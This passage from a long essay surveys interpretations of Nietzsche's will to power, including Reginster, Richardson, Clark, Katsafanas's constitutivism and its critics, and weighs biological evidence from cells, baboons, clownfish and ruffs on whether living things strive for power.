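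Reginster later applies the will to power to people in a much weaker position than the climber. In *Replies to Wallace, Queloz, and Kirwin*, Reginster (2023) defends an analysis of *ressentiment* as an expression of the will to power. *Ressentiment* is Nietzsche's term for the lasting hatred felt by people who cannot strike back at those who oppress them. In the *Genealogy*, they take revenge by spreading a morality in which their oppressors, the nobles, count as evil. This could plausibly be a case of overcoming resistance, because the weak cannot defeat the nobles' superiority by force and so change what counts as superior.

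### Richardson: growth in control

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which surveys work published up to 2025, the main alternative to Reginster's reading is John Richardson's. Richardson identifies power with growth in control. Katsafanas (2021), in *Review of John Richardson, Nietzsche's Values*, explains that only some kinds of growth count. A living thing gains power when it takes something foreign and competing and makes that thing's abilities serve its own projects, which Richardson calls incorporation. Merely destroying a competitor would not be enough.

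Richardson drew a related contrast between tyranny and mastery in *Nietzsche's System* (1996). One drive tyrannises over another by suppressing it, and masters another by letting it continue, more or less in its own way, as part of a larger activity. For example, the climber might force herself to ignore her fear of falling, and climb badly. Or she might learn to use the fear, so that it makes her test each hold before trusting it. In the second case, her drive to climb has gained a new ability.

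On this reading, power can be the way a drive pursues its goal. The climber's drive still aims at climbing, but it counts as will to power because it tends to bring more and more under its direction, first her fear, then perhaps her diet, her holidays and her choice of friends. She refuses the cable car because it would do nothing for her climbing.

Richardson agrees with Reginster that overcoming resistance is part of the will to power. But Katsafanas points out that a person can overcome resistance without growing, for example by dealing with an endless series of very minor obstacles. Someone who climbs the same route every Sunday for twenty years keeps overcoming resistance without getting better at climbing. Reginster could say that she wills power each time, while Richardson would have to say that she stopped willing it long ago.

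#### What the notebooks say about growth and resistance

Nietzsche's notes do not settle this dispute. In *Nietzsche on Productive Resistance*, Siemens (2018) discusses an 1888 note in which Nietzsche derives the will to resistance from a will to become and grow. A growing thing will inevitably run into others, so it must be willing to fight them. This suggests that growth comes first and resistance matters because of it, as Richardson would expect.

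Another note from the same year, which Siemens also quotes, supports Reginster's reading. Nietzsche describes sexual pleasure as a rhythm of small hindrances, each overcome just before the next arrives, and says this play of resistance and victory most strongly arouses the feeling of overflowing power. Nobody grows much by overcoming such small obstacles. Richardson could reply that Nietzsche is describing only a feeling of power, which can mislead.

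Nietzsche also distinguishes two kinds of displeasure in these notes. An obstacle too great for a person exhausts and weakens her, while one she can overcome stimulates her. So on either reading, the climber should pick a face she has a reasonable chance of getting up rather than the hardest one she can find.

#### The mountain has no will

Katsafanas agrees that incorporating an opposing will is one form of growth in power, and that Nietzsche valued it, but doubts that it is the only form. A person can spend years learning to write a novel, paint a portrait or climb a mountain, and finally manage something that would have been impossible at the start. This looks like an obvious case of growth, but the mountain has no will for the climber to incorporate. Her growth is in skill. Richardson can describe part of her progress as incorporating the fear that opposes her, but a fearless beginner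 would have just as much to learn.

Katsafanas also worries, more generally, that the more Richardson requires of the will to power, the less likely it is that all living things have one.

Ian Dunkle (2020) offers a definition that makes room for both readings. A person expresses will to power in an activity if either of two conditions holds:

- *Maximize.* She confronts and overcomes more resistance in the activity than she would without it.
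- *Grow.* The activity is part of an upward trend in the resistance that she confronts and overcomes.

The Sunday climber meets the first condition, as long as she would otherwise spend the day on the sofa. A patient recovering from an accident, who walks one step further each day, meets the second even if she overcomes very little. The definition handles cases well, but it does not explain why two different things both count as power. Katsafanas lists some ways growth and overcoming might be connected. Growth might be necessary for power, it might be a typical result of seeking power, or it might be the healthy form of something that can also exist in a stunted form. The second of these is the most modest claim, and ordinary experience supports it, since people who run regularly can usually run further.

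### A statement of values or a description of the world

On Clark's main reading, the wider doctrine expresses Nietzsche's values and makes no claim about how the world is. When he writes that life is will to power, he is presenting life in terms of what he admires. Miyasaki reports Clark's interpretations of two of the passages that seem to count against this reading. In section 22 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche admits that his picture of nature is only interpretation, and Clark concludes that he is promoting the value of power. In section 13, he replaces one needless purpose, self-preservation, with another, the discharge of strength. Clark compares this to a joke in which Nietzsche deliberately commits the fault he is criticising.

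If Clark is right, Nietzsche would admire the climber, but his doctrine would not explain why she climbs, and the passengers in the cable car would not be evidence against it. Her reading avoids attributing some implausible biology to Nietzsche. It also agrees with *The Antichrist*, where he defines the good in terms of power, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the growth of power is a better candidate than any other principle for unifying his values. But the same entry lists many passages in which he seems to be describing how minds, organisms or the whole world work. Section 13 is also harder to read as a joke because he repeated the point, apparently in earnest, in section 349 of *The Gay Science* a year later. Clark's own position may have shifted, since the entry places some of her later work with David Dudrick among readings of the will to power as a psychological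 hypothesis.

Other scholars accept that Nietzsche was giving an account of reality. Heidegger read him as offering a theory of what everything fundamentally is, and Richardson's 1996 book belongs to the same tradition. Günter Abel finds similarities between the doctrine and Leibniz's physics, and Gregory Moore connects it to the work of the embryologist Wilhelm Roux. Siemens emphasises that in the notebooks a force can act only against other forces. So resistance is part of what a force is, and conflict is present wherever anything happens, whether or not any creature wants it.

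Miyasaki takes this approach furthest. He argues that Nietzsche rejected three assumptions: that lasting things lie beneath the changes we observe, that separate causes bring about separate effects, and that purposes explain events. If there are no purposes, the will to power cannot be a desire or a goal. Miyasaki proposes that it describes the form of all activity, which always works against some obstacle. He accepts that this makes the doctrine close to a tautology, since nothing that acts can fail to achieve power in this sense. But he thinks the doctrine is still useful for ruling out false explanations, such as those that appeal to free will.

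On Miyasaki's proposal, the will to power could not explain why the climber refused to ride the cable car. She works against gravity, but so does the car's motor, and the passengers press against their seats, so the will to power would be equally present in all of them. Yet Nietzsche seems to want it to explain choices of this kind. He says that living things often risk their safety for the sake of power, which implies that they could have stayed safe and that something explains why they didn't.

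### Stern's case against any theory of the drives

Reginster's and Richardson's readings both depend on a reasonably clear idea of what a drive is, which Stern argues Nietzsche never had. In different places Nietzsche calls revenge a drive, an affect (a surge of emotion) and the result of an affect. Modern commentators often use hunger as their standard example of a drive, but Stern found only one passage in the published works where Nietzsche calls it a drive, and there Nietzsche is saying that it is unlike the others.

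Stern finds similar problems in Nietzsche's account of what people can know about drives. Nietzsche thinks people are largely ignorant of their own drives, yet he confidently uses drives to explain the conduct of famous individuals and whole peoples. He also gives conflicting accounts of how drives relate to conscious thought. In one section of *Daybreak* (1881), he treats a person's deliberate reasons as an important motive, though other motives may outweigh them. In *Twilight of the Idols*, he denies that there are any mental causes. Stern argues that dating the passages does not resolve these conflicts, because most of the conflicting positions recur throughout the 1880s.

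Stern also thinks that attempts to tidy this up have failed. Katsafanas did not want to treat drives as little people, but on his account they make certain things stand out to a person, and making something stand out can be a deliberate act, which requires noticing it first. Nietzsche does sometimes write as if drives were little people, as when he says that they know how to hurt one another. Richardson, in a 2009 paper, took drives to be animal instincts older than society and language, but a drive towards little talking is hardly older than language.

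Stern thinks Nietzsche was consistent only in opposing the belief, which Stern associates with Socrates, that people weigh their options, freely do what they think right, and know why they did it. If the climber said she had refused the cable car for the fresh air, Nietzsche would doubt her. But he would have several incompatible accounts of what really moved her, and no settled way of choosing among them.

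The evidence for inconsistency is strong and should lower our confidence that Reginster or Richardson has recovered what Nietzsche meant, but it does not show that their ideas are false. Stern allows philosophers to build a theory inspired by Nietzsche, as long as they admit where it conflicts with him. Whether such a theory accurately describes people, or other living things, is a separate question.

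### Which readings make power a final end

Another choice helps to separate the readings. Suppose the cable car has broken down, and the climber can take either a hard route she has climbed many times or an easier one that would teach her a new technique. The table shows what to expect under each reading, other things being equal.

| Reading | Cable car or rock? | Familiar hard route or easier new one? | Status of power |
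|---|---|---|---|
| Power as every drive's goal | Whichever brings more power | Probably the new one | The only final end |
| Reginster | Rock | The familiar one | A final end alongside others |
| Richardson | Rock, if she has a drive to climb | The new one | A way of pursuing other ends |
| Clark, as psychology | Depends on her other desires | Depends on her other desires | One desire among others |
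| Clark, as values | No prediction | No prediction | Something Nietzsche values |
| Miyasaki | No prediction | No prediction | A feature of all activity |

Reginster's place in the table is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with Richardson because both make power a structural feature of drives that have other aims. Krch similarly argues that the will to power is a tendency of each drive, not a desire. But Reginster's climber looks for obstacles. A person whose drives merely tend to overcome whatever is in their way would have no reason to do that, and might prefer an easier route. The climber needs some other desire before anything can resist her, but she wants the overcoming for its own sake, which is enough to make it a final end.

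On Clark's psychological reading, some people might want to be effective only because it gets them other things, while others might also enjoy it for its own sake.

Richardson's reading is the clearest case of power as a way of pursuing ends. His climber might have no interest in power and dislike competition, yet still let climbing take over her life. Evidence for Reginster's reading would be people sometimes giving up something they want for the sake of a harder struggle, while evidence for Richardson's would be people tending to expand the pursuits they care about and make the rest of their lives serve those pursuits. A stamp collector whose collection keeps growing may be as good an example of this as a general.

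## The argument that all action aims at power

Paul Katsafanas argues in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013) that anyone who acts at all aims at power, in Reginster's sense of meeting resistance and overcoming it. He believes Nietzsche held this view, but he mainly wants to show that it is true. He thinks that even the people in the cable car want some resistance, though they seem happy without the hard routes that Reginster's climber looks for.

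### Constitutive aims

A constitutive aim is an aim that something must have to be the kind of thing it is. On Katsafanas's definition, every instance of the kind has the aim, and having it is part of what makes something an instance. The usual example is checkmate in chess. Two people who move the pieces to make a pleasing pattern are not playing chess, even if all their moves are legal, because neither is trying to checkmate the other.

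The aim of checkmate also sets a standard of success in chess. A move is good if it brings checkmate closer, and a player has a reason to make it. Someone who dislikes this standard can stop playing, but Katsafanas argues that nobody can stop acting, since deciding to stop would be another action. So if action has a constitutive aim, everyone has that aim, whatever else they want.

He thinks action has two aims. One is what he calls agential activity, which means acting in ways you approve of and would still approve of if you knew more about your motives. The other is power.

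### From drives to resistance

Leffler (2016), in *The Foundations of Agency*, quotes the argument for power, which runs as follows:

1. Drives aim at their own expression in some activity, and their objects are only occasions for it.
2. Actions that come from drives aim at meeting and overcoming resistance.
3. All human actions come from drives.
4. So all human actions aim at meeting and overcoming resistance.

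The second step depends on a contrast between drives and ordinary desires. Someone who desires a picture is satisfied when it is finished. A creative drive is satisfied only during creative activity, so it leads a painter to look for projects that will keep her painting. Presumably, a project with no difficulties would give the drive too little to do. Robertson (2017) explains in *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* that the will to power is then the form that every action takes when it comes from a drive, rather than an additional drive.

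Katsafanas also cites evidence that people are most satisfied by challenges that are neither too easy nor beyond their abilities. Leffler replies that this evidence shows only that some activities satisfy people in this way.

The second step also has a gap, because an activity can last a long time without being difficult. A pianist who wants to play all evening can play one easy tune after another, and hard pieces might make her stop sooner. Katsafanas could say that even easy tunes involve a little resistance, but he would then have to show that the pianist aims at that resistance. Most of the dispute about his theory concerns such slight resistances.

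### Glasses, coffee and squash

In *Normativity and the Will to Power*, Andrew Huddleston tests the theory against an ordinary day and finds that he wants resistance in some activities but not in others. He is very short-sighted, so he leaves his glasses in the same place every night to avoid having to hunt for them in the morning. When he has coffee, he doesn't want the machine to be broken. But at the gym he may turn up the resistance on the rowing machine, and at squash he would rather face someone near his own level than someone he can easily beat. He also argues that sipping iced tea on a porch does not seem to aim at power in any sense.

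One of Katsafanas's replies to cases like these is that people want only the kind of resistance that belongs to what they are doing. A squash player, for example, wants a good opponent but not a broken racket. This saves the theory from implying that people would cut off their limbs to make daily life more challenging. But it does not help with the glasses, because the resistance that belongs to finding them is the difficulty of finding them, which Huddleston arranges to avoid.

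Katsafanas also sets a low bar for resistance. He says that even when he is loafing on a couch watching a sitcom, he has to follow the programme, hold himself up and resist desires to do something else. Silk, in a review of *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, suggests a lazier viewer, who lies with his head at the perfect angle and is content to let his eyes close. Leffler adds that things other than actions involve resistance too. For example, a shelf holds a book up against gravity, but nobody thinks the shelf aims to do so.

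The low bar shows at most that resistance is always present. Huddleston points out that every action also uses energy, but not every action aims at using energy. As with the pilot's clouds, we can test whether an action aims at resistance by asking whether anyone would miss the resistance if it were gone. If Huddleston woke up with perfect eyesight, he would hardly miss the small challenge of reaching for his glasses.

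Katsafanas could answer that the aim is unconscious, since he does not require people to know that they are seeking resistance. People do misunderstand their own motives, so this may be true. But the theory then gets no support from how people experience their actions, and its defenders can easily explain away any counterexample. Huddleston compares such replies to the way students defend the idea that everyone is always selfish, by redescribing each generous act as selfish.

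### Small acts and larger ones

Katsafanas also replies that an act may aim at power by being part of a larger activity that does. Someone who moves a pen across a page may not be looking for resistance in the movement, but she is writing a paper and wants the intellectual challenge of writing it. Similarly, the glasses and the coffee may be part of a day's work, and the afternoon on the porch may be preparation for a hard week.

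Silk objects that the theory becomes too easy to prove if every part of an action shares the aim of the whole. The largest action anyone performs is living a life, and plausibly, everyone must aim to overcome some resistance in doing so. It would follow that every act aims at power, even acts people perform only to save themselves trouble. The same reasoning would prove that all action aims at rest, because everyone also means to get some rest during their life.

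The reply also changes the kind of power in question. Huddleston suggests that someone who drinks coffee to function may be seeking power as capacity, which would make her more like Hobbes's restless people than Reginster's climber.

### Ordinary desires

Leffler focuses on the third step, that all human actions come from drives. He wants to watch Tottenham Hotspur play football, and thinks his circumstances and a general disposition to form desires may be enough to explain this desire. Nearly everyone, including Katsafanas, already accepts that desires can move people to act, so Leffler argues that it is simpler to leave out drives when a desire explains the action. Katsafanas follows Nietzsche in holding that drives produce desires, but Leffler finds no argument that they produce all desires.

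Simplicity alone does not settle this. Drives may explain patterns that would be puzzling if people had only separate desires, such as an aggressive man's habit of seeing insults where nobody intended any. But this supports only the claim that some actions come from drives, and Katsafanas's argument requires that all of them do. Leffler also argues that people sometimes want less resistance. In a casual chat with a friend, any difficulty is at best an annoying distraction. If he is right about even one such action, power is not a constitutive aim of action.

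Huddleston argues that even if every human action did aim at resistance, this might not be what makes it an action. Species with kidneys also have hearts, but having a heart is not what makes something a creature with kidneys. On his own simpler, rough account, an agent acts when it does something for the sake of a goal that it in some way represents to itself. One can imagine creatures that pursue goals like this and have no interest in obstacles, and it would be strange to deny that they act. This seems to be the most serious objection to the theory, because even a complete survey of human motives could show at most that all human beings seek resistance, not that every possible agent must.

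### From aiming at power to its value

Katsafanas also wants to show that people have reason to value power, which would give Nietzsche a standard for judging moralities. Other commentators have tried to argue more directly from the will to power to the value of power. Brian Leiter, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy*, compares their reasoning to John Stuart Mill's defence of utilitarianism. Mill argued that we show something is desirable by showing that people desire it, just as we show something is visible by showing that people see it. Leiter gives the standard objection that "visible" means people can see a thing, while "desirable" here means they ought to desire it. Even if everyone desired only power, it would not follow that they ought to desire it.

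Leiter considers repairing the argument by assuming that something can be valuable for a person only if that person can care about it. If people can care only about power, then only power can be valuable for them. This version is valid, but very few people would accept that power is the only thing anyone can desire. Leiter rejects that claim and doubts that Nietzsche believed it. In *Ecce Homo* (1888), where Nietzsche reviews his earlier books one by one, he says almost nothing about the will to power.

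In *The role of life in the Genealogy*, Hussain agrees that Nietzsche did not think every desire was a desire for power, and bases the connection to power on life instead. He takes the will to power to be a tendency to grow, expand and dominate that is essential to living things. A biologist can say that living things tend to replicate without supposing that an amoeba wants offspring, and Nietzsche could likewise say that they tend toward power without supposing that they want it. This also explains why Nietzsche barely mentions the will to power in *Ecce Homo*, since he constantly asks there whether moralities serve life or undermine it.

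It does not yet explain why anyone should go along with the tendency. Hussain suggests that Nietzsche shared a belief common among nineteenth-century thinkers who had given up on guidance from God. They held that if no commands come from outside nature, people can look for direction only in their own natural constitution, and it is pointless to question the most basic tendency they find there. Hussain's model for this is Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that pain and pleasure determine what people will do and show them what they ought to do.

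Hussain claims only that Nietzsche probably found this reasoning convincing, not that it is valid. He may well be right about Nietzsche, but his own comparison shows why the reasoning fails. Even if a tendency to replicate is essential to life, it does not follow that everyone ought to have as many children as possible.

### Enoch's objection

Katsafanas's argument allows people to want things other than power. He holds that any aim gives the person who has it some reason to pursue it, though other reasons may outweigh that reason. On his view, the aim of power is special because nobody can give it up. The philosopher David Enoch had already argued against theories of this type that being inescapable makes no difference. In a passage that Huddleston quotes, he says that inferring what people should do from what they inescapably do is no better than inferring it from what they actually do.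 Katsafanas answers that the reason comes from the aim, and that the aim's being inescapable shows only that everyone has the reason.

Huddleston responds by imagining that powerful economists spray a potion into the atmosphere that makes everyone try to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences in everything they do. People could then aim at nothing else, but it is hard to believe that the potion has given them new and overriding reasons. Katsafanas could say that maximising preference satisfaction is not the real aim of action, but he would then seem to be relying on a view about what people ought to aim at. He could also say that the potion creates only weak reasons. But if power also gives only weak reasons, other reasons must determine most of what people should do, and his theory does not explain why those reasons have force.

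According to Robertson, calling an action successful may mean only that it achieved its aim, or it may mean that the action was good. A burglar who opens a safe has succeeded in the first sense. Katsafanas needs the second, and Robertson argues that he has not shown how to get from the first sense to the second.

The low bar for resistance also makes it unclear why anyone should attempt something harder than watching a sitcom, if watching one already involves enough resistance to count as seeking power. Katsafanas answers that reasons from power add up. On any one evening, tiredness may give him more reason to watch television than to work on a philosophical problem. Over many evenings, he thinks, the reasons for loafing come and go, but he always has a reason from power to do the harder work. Robertson points out that loafing also involves some power, so if all reasons have equal weight,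 as Katsafanas assumes, there are as many for loafing as for philosophy. Katsafanas could give greater weight to the harder activity, but then he would be assuming that more power is better, which is what he set out to show. Merely having power as an aim does not make more of it better. As Silk notes, a person can reasonably want to make money without wanting to make as much as possible.

### The pessimist's reply

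A pessimist such as Schopenhauer could accept that everyone aims at overcoming resistance and say that this endless search for obstacles is what is wrong with life. Someone addicted to a drug may also have an aim she cannot get rid of, and she can reasonably wish she had never acquired it.

In a passage of *Twilight of the Idols* that Hussain quotes, Nietzsche responds that one would have to stand outside life to judge its value. When living people condemn life, he says, they only show that their own life is in decline. But the addict can see that her addiction is harming her without standing outside it. And if being alive disqualifies people from condemning life, it also disqualifies them from praising it, as Nietzsche does.

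Katsafanas has a better response, which relies on his other constitutive aim. He holds that everyone aims to approve of their actions in full knowledge of the motives behind them. If the will to power is always one of those motives, a pessimist who disapproves of it can never fully approve of anything she does. Silk doubts this, because people can approve of an action without approving of everything that led to it. A man might be glad that he gave money to a hospital and ashamed that he did it to outshine his brother.

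Even if Katsafanas is right, he has shown only that the pessimist is divided against herself. In *Recent Work on Nietzsche's Moral Psychology and Ethics*, he discusses Tom Stern's suggestion that a divided life may not be especially bad and can even look "tragic-heroic". He replies that Nietzsche belongs to a long tradition, including Rousseau, Hegel and Marx, that has argued for unity, though he allows that its arguments may not be decisive. The pessimist can grant that unity is usually good and still object that an addict who came to approve of her addiction would be more unified than one who fought it, and probably no better off.

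### A more modest claim

Huddleston prefers two weaker claims, which he thinks are closer to Nietzsche's real insight. The first is that in some pursuits people want to meet resistance as well as reach their goal. The squash player is a clear case, and so is anyone who puts down a crossword because it is too easy. The second is that a desire for power motivates people far more often than they have supposed, including in actions that seem unrelated to power.

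The objections to Katsafanas do not refute either claim, because neither is about every action. Some people could have little interest in power even if both claims are true, so only observation can show how much a particular person wants power and whether she wants it for its own sake. Finding this out could be difficult even in a simple case. Nietzsche thought that people are often kind because it makes them feel powerful. If so, a generous woman should lose some of her interest in giving if she has to give anonymously and cannot see the results. But she would also lose interest if she only wanted thanks. It would be a better test to keep her name secret but let her see how much the recipient had come to depend on her.

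## Biological evidence on whether living things strive for power

Nietzsche's claim that living things strive for power should hold for bacteria and trees as well as for people. Moore's *Nietzsche, Biology and Metaphor* (2002) traces much of the science behind the claim to two biologists Nietzsche read in the 1880s, Wilhelm Roux and William Rolph. Both described real features of organisms, but Nietzsche added the interpretation that these features were signs of a striving for power.

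### Roux and the struggle inside the body

Muscles grow with training, and bones thicken where they carry more weight. In *Der Kampf der Theile im Organismus* (*The Struggle of the Parts in the Organism*, 1881), the embryologist Roux wanted to explain how parts of a body adapt to how they are used. Swiatczak (2025) notes in *Wilhelm Roux, The Struggle of Parts* that Darwin had explained how species come to fit their surroundings, but this internal fit still needed a mechanical explanation.

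Roux argued that molecules, cells, tissues and organs each compete with others of their own kind for food and space. A part that responds more strongly to use takes in more food and grows, leaving less for its neighbours. For example, a mother's bones may suffer while she breastfeeds. If one organ won outright, the body would die, so the bodies that survive are those whose organs stay roughly in balance.

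The growth of muscles and bones could be observed, but the competition proposed as its cause was largely a hypothesis. Roux also wrongly assumed that children inherit the improvements their parents' organs acquire through use. Even so, according to Verkoelen, Darwin thought Roux's book "the most important book on Evolution" to have appeared for some time.

Moore argues that Nietzsche's picture of a person as a conflict of forces that settles temporarily into a hierarchy came from Roux. But Nietzsche changed the theory in two ways. Roux thought that the parts of an organism live only to preserve themselves, whereas Nietzsche thought that they try to command one another. Roux also wrote that living processes must have "hunger", by which he meant a chemical affinity for food and not a conscious sensation, but Nietzsche supposed that every organic structure thinks, feels and wills. Nietzsche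 had been more careful in 1881, when he noted that talk of a struggle among cells was only figurative language borrowed from human feelings.

Roux was right that cells compete. Swiatczak cites evidence from the skin and the gut, and there is also evidence from the human oesophagus. *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age* (Martincorena et al., 2018) found that cells with mutations in a single gene, NOTCH1, had taken over between 12% and 80% of the lining in middle-aged and elderly people. This is not evidence that the cells want the space, because a mutation that helps a cell leave slightly more descendants than its neighbours will spread whether or not the cells want anything.

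### Rolph and insatiable growth

Rolph, an Anglo-German zoologist, argued in *Biologische Probleme* that simple organisms take in far more than they need to stay alive. Dunkle (2018), in *Moral physiology and vivisection of the soul*, quotes Rolph's conclusion that life is "a struggle for increased acquisition". In his account, a cell absorbs material until it can hold no more and then divides, and the two new cells do the same. He thought that animals fight for mere survival only in hard times, and that species evolve when food is plentiful.

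Nietzsche read Rolph shortly before he wrote section 349 of *The Gay Science*, which claims that abundance is the rule in nature and distress the exception. A review of Moore's *Nietzsche, Biology and Metaphor* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes Moore for relying almost entirely on Nietzsche's notebooks, but here the resemblance to Rolph is plain in a book that Nietzsche published.

Nietzsche's main addition to Rolph's theory was power. He also disagreed with Rolph's view that organisms act to escape discomfort, starting with hunger. He thought they act because they have surplus strength that needs an outlet.

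When an organism takes in more than it needs, that is weak evidence against a drive for self-preservation. Roux had already recognized that an organism that only replaced what it used up would have no reserves in a shortage. A bear in autumn eats far more than it needs each day, but it would probably die in its den if it didn't.

Rolph's theory raises another problem for Nietzsche, because Rolph found the same tendency to accumulate in crystals. A crystal in a solution grows without wanting to, so expansion alone is not evidence that something wants to expand, or wants anything at all. For evidence that it wants to expand, we would need to see it choose expansion over another available option.

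Dunkle thinks Nietzsche borrowed from Rolph for a limited purpose. He was attacking the view, common long before Darwin, that all of an organism's processes serve to keep it or its species going. Kant described trees in this way, and Herbert Spencer built an ethics on the idea. Spencer began with organisms that merely keep themselves alive, moved up through more active animals to those that raise their young, and concluded that evolution would eventually make people altruistic. According to Dunkle, Nietzsche wanted to remove the first step of this argument, and of a similar one in Schopenhauer, and his biology otherwise contributes little to his psychology. If so, his psychology could be right even if he was wrong about bacteria.

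### The protoplasm

In his notebooks, Nietzsche applied the theory to protoplasm, the living substance of cells. He had in mind creatures such as amoebae, which move and feed by pushing out temporary arms called pseudopodia. He wrote in 1888 that protoplasm reaches out from will to power, not hunger, to look for something that resists it, and then tries to overcome whatever it touches and make it part of itself. He saw feeding as a later and narrower form of this activity. In a note from 1887, he similarly explained cell division as what happens when a cell fails to incorporate what it has seized.

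Someone looking through a microscope could have seen the cell extend its arms, take in food and divide, but Nietzsche added the idea that it was searching for resistance. If he was right, the cell's behavior would be strong evidence for Reginster's reading, since even the simplest creatures would be looking for obstacles.

Biologists now explain feeding and division in more ordinary terms. The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium* finds bacteria by moving towards folic acid, which they release. This response does not make it prefer prey that resists. To support Nietzsche, an amoeba would have to choose the more resistant of two equally nourishing meals. The gut bacterium *E. coli* typically divides after growing by a roughly fixed amount, whatever its initial size, so division is not a loss of control.

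*Dictyostelium* amoebae also behave in a way that Nietzsche's theory would not predict, since some of them die with no apparent gain in power. When food runs out, up to 100,000 amoebae gather into a single body. About a fifth of them die to form a stalk that lifts the rest, which become spores. Natural selection can explain this sacrifice if the cells are close relatives, because the survivors then carry many of the same genes.

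### Contests for rank

Social animals that fight for dominance are better evidence for Nietzsche. Shivani, Huchard and Lukas (2022), in *The effect of dominance rank on female reproductive success in social mammals*, combined 187 studies of 86 species and found that higher-ranking females generally reproduce more successfully. But high rank can also be stressful. Gesquiere and colleagues (2011), in *Life at the Top*, followed 125 wild male baboons over nine years and found much higher levels of stress hormones in the top-ranking males than in the males just below them.

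Nietzsche said that the path to power usually leads away from happiness, and the baboon evidence seems to support this. However, a stress hormone is only a rough guide to how an animal feels. If rank brings more offspring, natural selection will favour animals that compete for it, even if competing makes them less comfortable. That could explain why the contests exist, but it wouldn't show what the baboons want from them.

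### Living things that hold back

Many organisms spend long periods without expanding. Some bacteria turn into spores when food is short and can stay dormant for years. Others persist for far longer on almost no energy. *Aerobic microbial life persists in oxic marine sediment as old as 101.5 million years* (Morono et al., 2020) reports that microbes from sediment beneath the South Pacific increased in number by up to ten thousand times within 68 days of being given food.

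Nietzsche could say that these microbes had a drive to expand all along and that hardship had restricted it. Their quick recovery fits that description, but it fits equally well with the view that natural selection favours microbes that wait when growth is impossible and grow when it isn't. The conditions in the sediment are a bigger problem for his claim that distress is the exception in nature. *Global distribution of microbial abundance and biomass in subseafloor sediment* (Kallmeyer et al., 2012) estimated that about as many microbes live under the sea floor as in all the world's soil, and much of that sediment is extremely poor in food.

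Most mammals and birds stop growing at maturity, even when they have plenty to eat. Rolph replied that the surplus food then goes into reproduction. This is reasonable, but offspring are separate creatures that may compete with their parents, so it is not obvious that a parent gains power by having them.

Some animals even benefit from getting smaller. In *Individual clown anemonefish shrink to survive heat stress and social conflict*, Versteeg and colleagues (2025) measured 134 clownfish during a marine heatwave. About three-quarters became shorter at some point, and shrinking improved their chances of survival.

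Clownfish also hold back for social reasons. A group in one anemone consists of a breeding pair and a queue of smaller fish that do not breed. Peter Buston reported in *Size and growth modification in clownfish* (2003) that each fish limits its growth to stay smaller than the one ranked above it. A fish that grew too large would risk a fight and eviction. Staying small lets a fish keep its place, and it may eventually inherit the breeding position. A defender of Nietzsche could therefore call this a patient way of pursuing rank.

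The ruff, a wading bird, is harder to explain in this way. Most males fight for small mating territories, but males called satellites hold no territory and court females alongside a male that does. Faeders, a third and much rarer type, look like females and mate by stealth. *A supergene determines highly divergent male reproductive morphs in the ruff* (Küpper et al., 2016) shows that a male's type depends on an inverted stretch of chromosome containing about 125 genes. A satellite therefore remains one for life and is not waiting to gain a territory later. The inversion is about 3.8 million years old, so males that don't compete for territory have evidently reproduced well enough for it to persist.

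If power means capacity, then a faeder, a male ruff that looks like a female, has power because it manages to mate. But by that definition any successful way of living counts as powerful, even sitting still, and we can no longer use the claim that life strives for power to predict what an organism will do.

### Why a trait evolved and what the animal wants

Animals that liked sweet food left more descendants because sugar provides energy. But a monkey eating a fig may want only the fig, not energy or descendants. The reason a desire evolved can therefore differ from what the animal wants.

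Suppose that a liking for dominance spread among baboons because dominant males fathered more young. A particular baboon might still want dominance as a final end, and keep fighting for it after he had become infertile. So the fact that natural selection favours reproduction does not show that animals want power only as a means.

A trait that brings an organism power doesn't show that the organism desires power. A tall tree takes light from its neighbours, and its height probably evolved because of this competition, but a tree has no brain and, as far as anyone can tell, no desires.

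To find out whether an animal wants dominance itself, experimenters have to separate dominance from its usual rewards. Couppis and Kennedy (2008) came close to this in *The rewarding effect of aggression is reduced by nucleus accumbens dopamine receptor antagonism in mice*. Male mice learned to poke a target with their noses to make a rival appear briefly in their cage, and they attacked the rival when it came. Drugs that blocked dopamine in a part of the brain involved in reward made them poke the target less.

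A mouse that fought only to keep its home safe would have left the target alone, because rivals came only when the mouse used it. These mice therefore seem to have found something rewarding in the encounter itself. The reward could have been the fighting or the winning, but wanting either is different from wanting a general ability to get things done. A mouse also cannot know that a victory in a laboratory cage will be of no use to it later. The experiment is good evidence that some animals seek out conflict beyond what defence requires, but it falls far short of showing that all living things have a will to power.

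### Richardson's Darwinian account

In *Nietzsche's New Darwinism* (2004), John Richardson tries to reconcile the will to power with natural selection. He uses what he calls a thin notion of purpose, in which a drive aims at whatever result explains why selection favoured it. Hunger therefore aims at eating, whether or not the animal has that aim in mind. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Richardson finds two views in Nietzsche. In the first, the will to power comes before selection and supplies the raw material that selection shapes. In the second, selection comes first and has favoured drives to control other organisms, or other drives in the same organism, because these drives served reproduction best.

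Richardson defends the second view, though he thinks Nietzsche was more committed to the first. The second is much more plausible because it doesn't require a natural force that biologists have failed to notice. It also allows power to be a final end, because a drive that evolved through selection to seek control could keep seeking it even when this does nothing for reproduction.

But the second view supports a weaker claim than Nietzsche's. If selection favours control only where control helps an organism reproduce, it will favour dormancy or submission where those help more, as it has favoured dormancy in spore-forming bacteria and submission in ruffs. The will to power would then be a common and successful strategy rather than the essence of life. Richardson's thin notion of purpose also applies equally to a bacterium and a baboon, so we can't use it to determine which of them, if either,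 wants control.

According to a discussion published by Nietzsche Circle, he also proposes, more boldly, that selection itself might tend towards the growth and expansion of a lineage, so that power would be its ultimate result and not just a useful strategy. Evolution does not reliably work like that. The tapeworm lineage, for example, has done well by giving up its ancestors' ability to digest food in a gut, because tapeworms can absorb food that their hosts have already digested.

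The reviewer also doubts that the theory is Nietzsche's, since Nietzsche seems not to have noticed that his two views conflict and offered no observations of his own to support either. Richardson presents the theory as a rational reconstruction, so that doubt matters less if we are asking whether the theory is true. Its most promising claim about animals is the modest one that selection has given some of them a taste for control. Biologists could test this one species at a time by checking whether animals still compete for rank when it no longer brings them food, safety or mates.

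## Psychological and economic studies of whether people want power for itself

Experimenters can tell people, but not baboons, exactly what a position of power will bring. They can therefore offer people power that has no further use and see who will give something up to get it. Economists have run several such experiments since about 2010. Psychologists had been studying the desire for power for decades before that, and philosophers had already suggested how people might come to want something for itself after first valuing it as a means.

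### How a means can become an end

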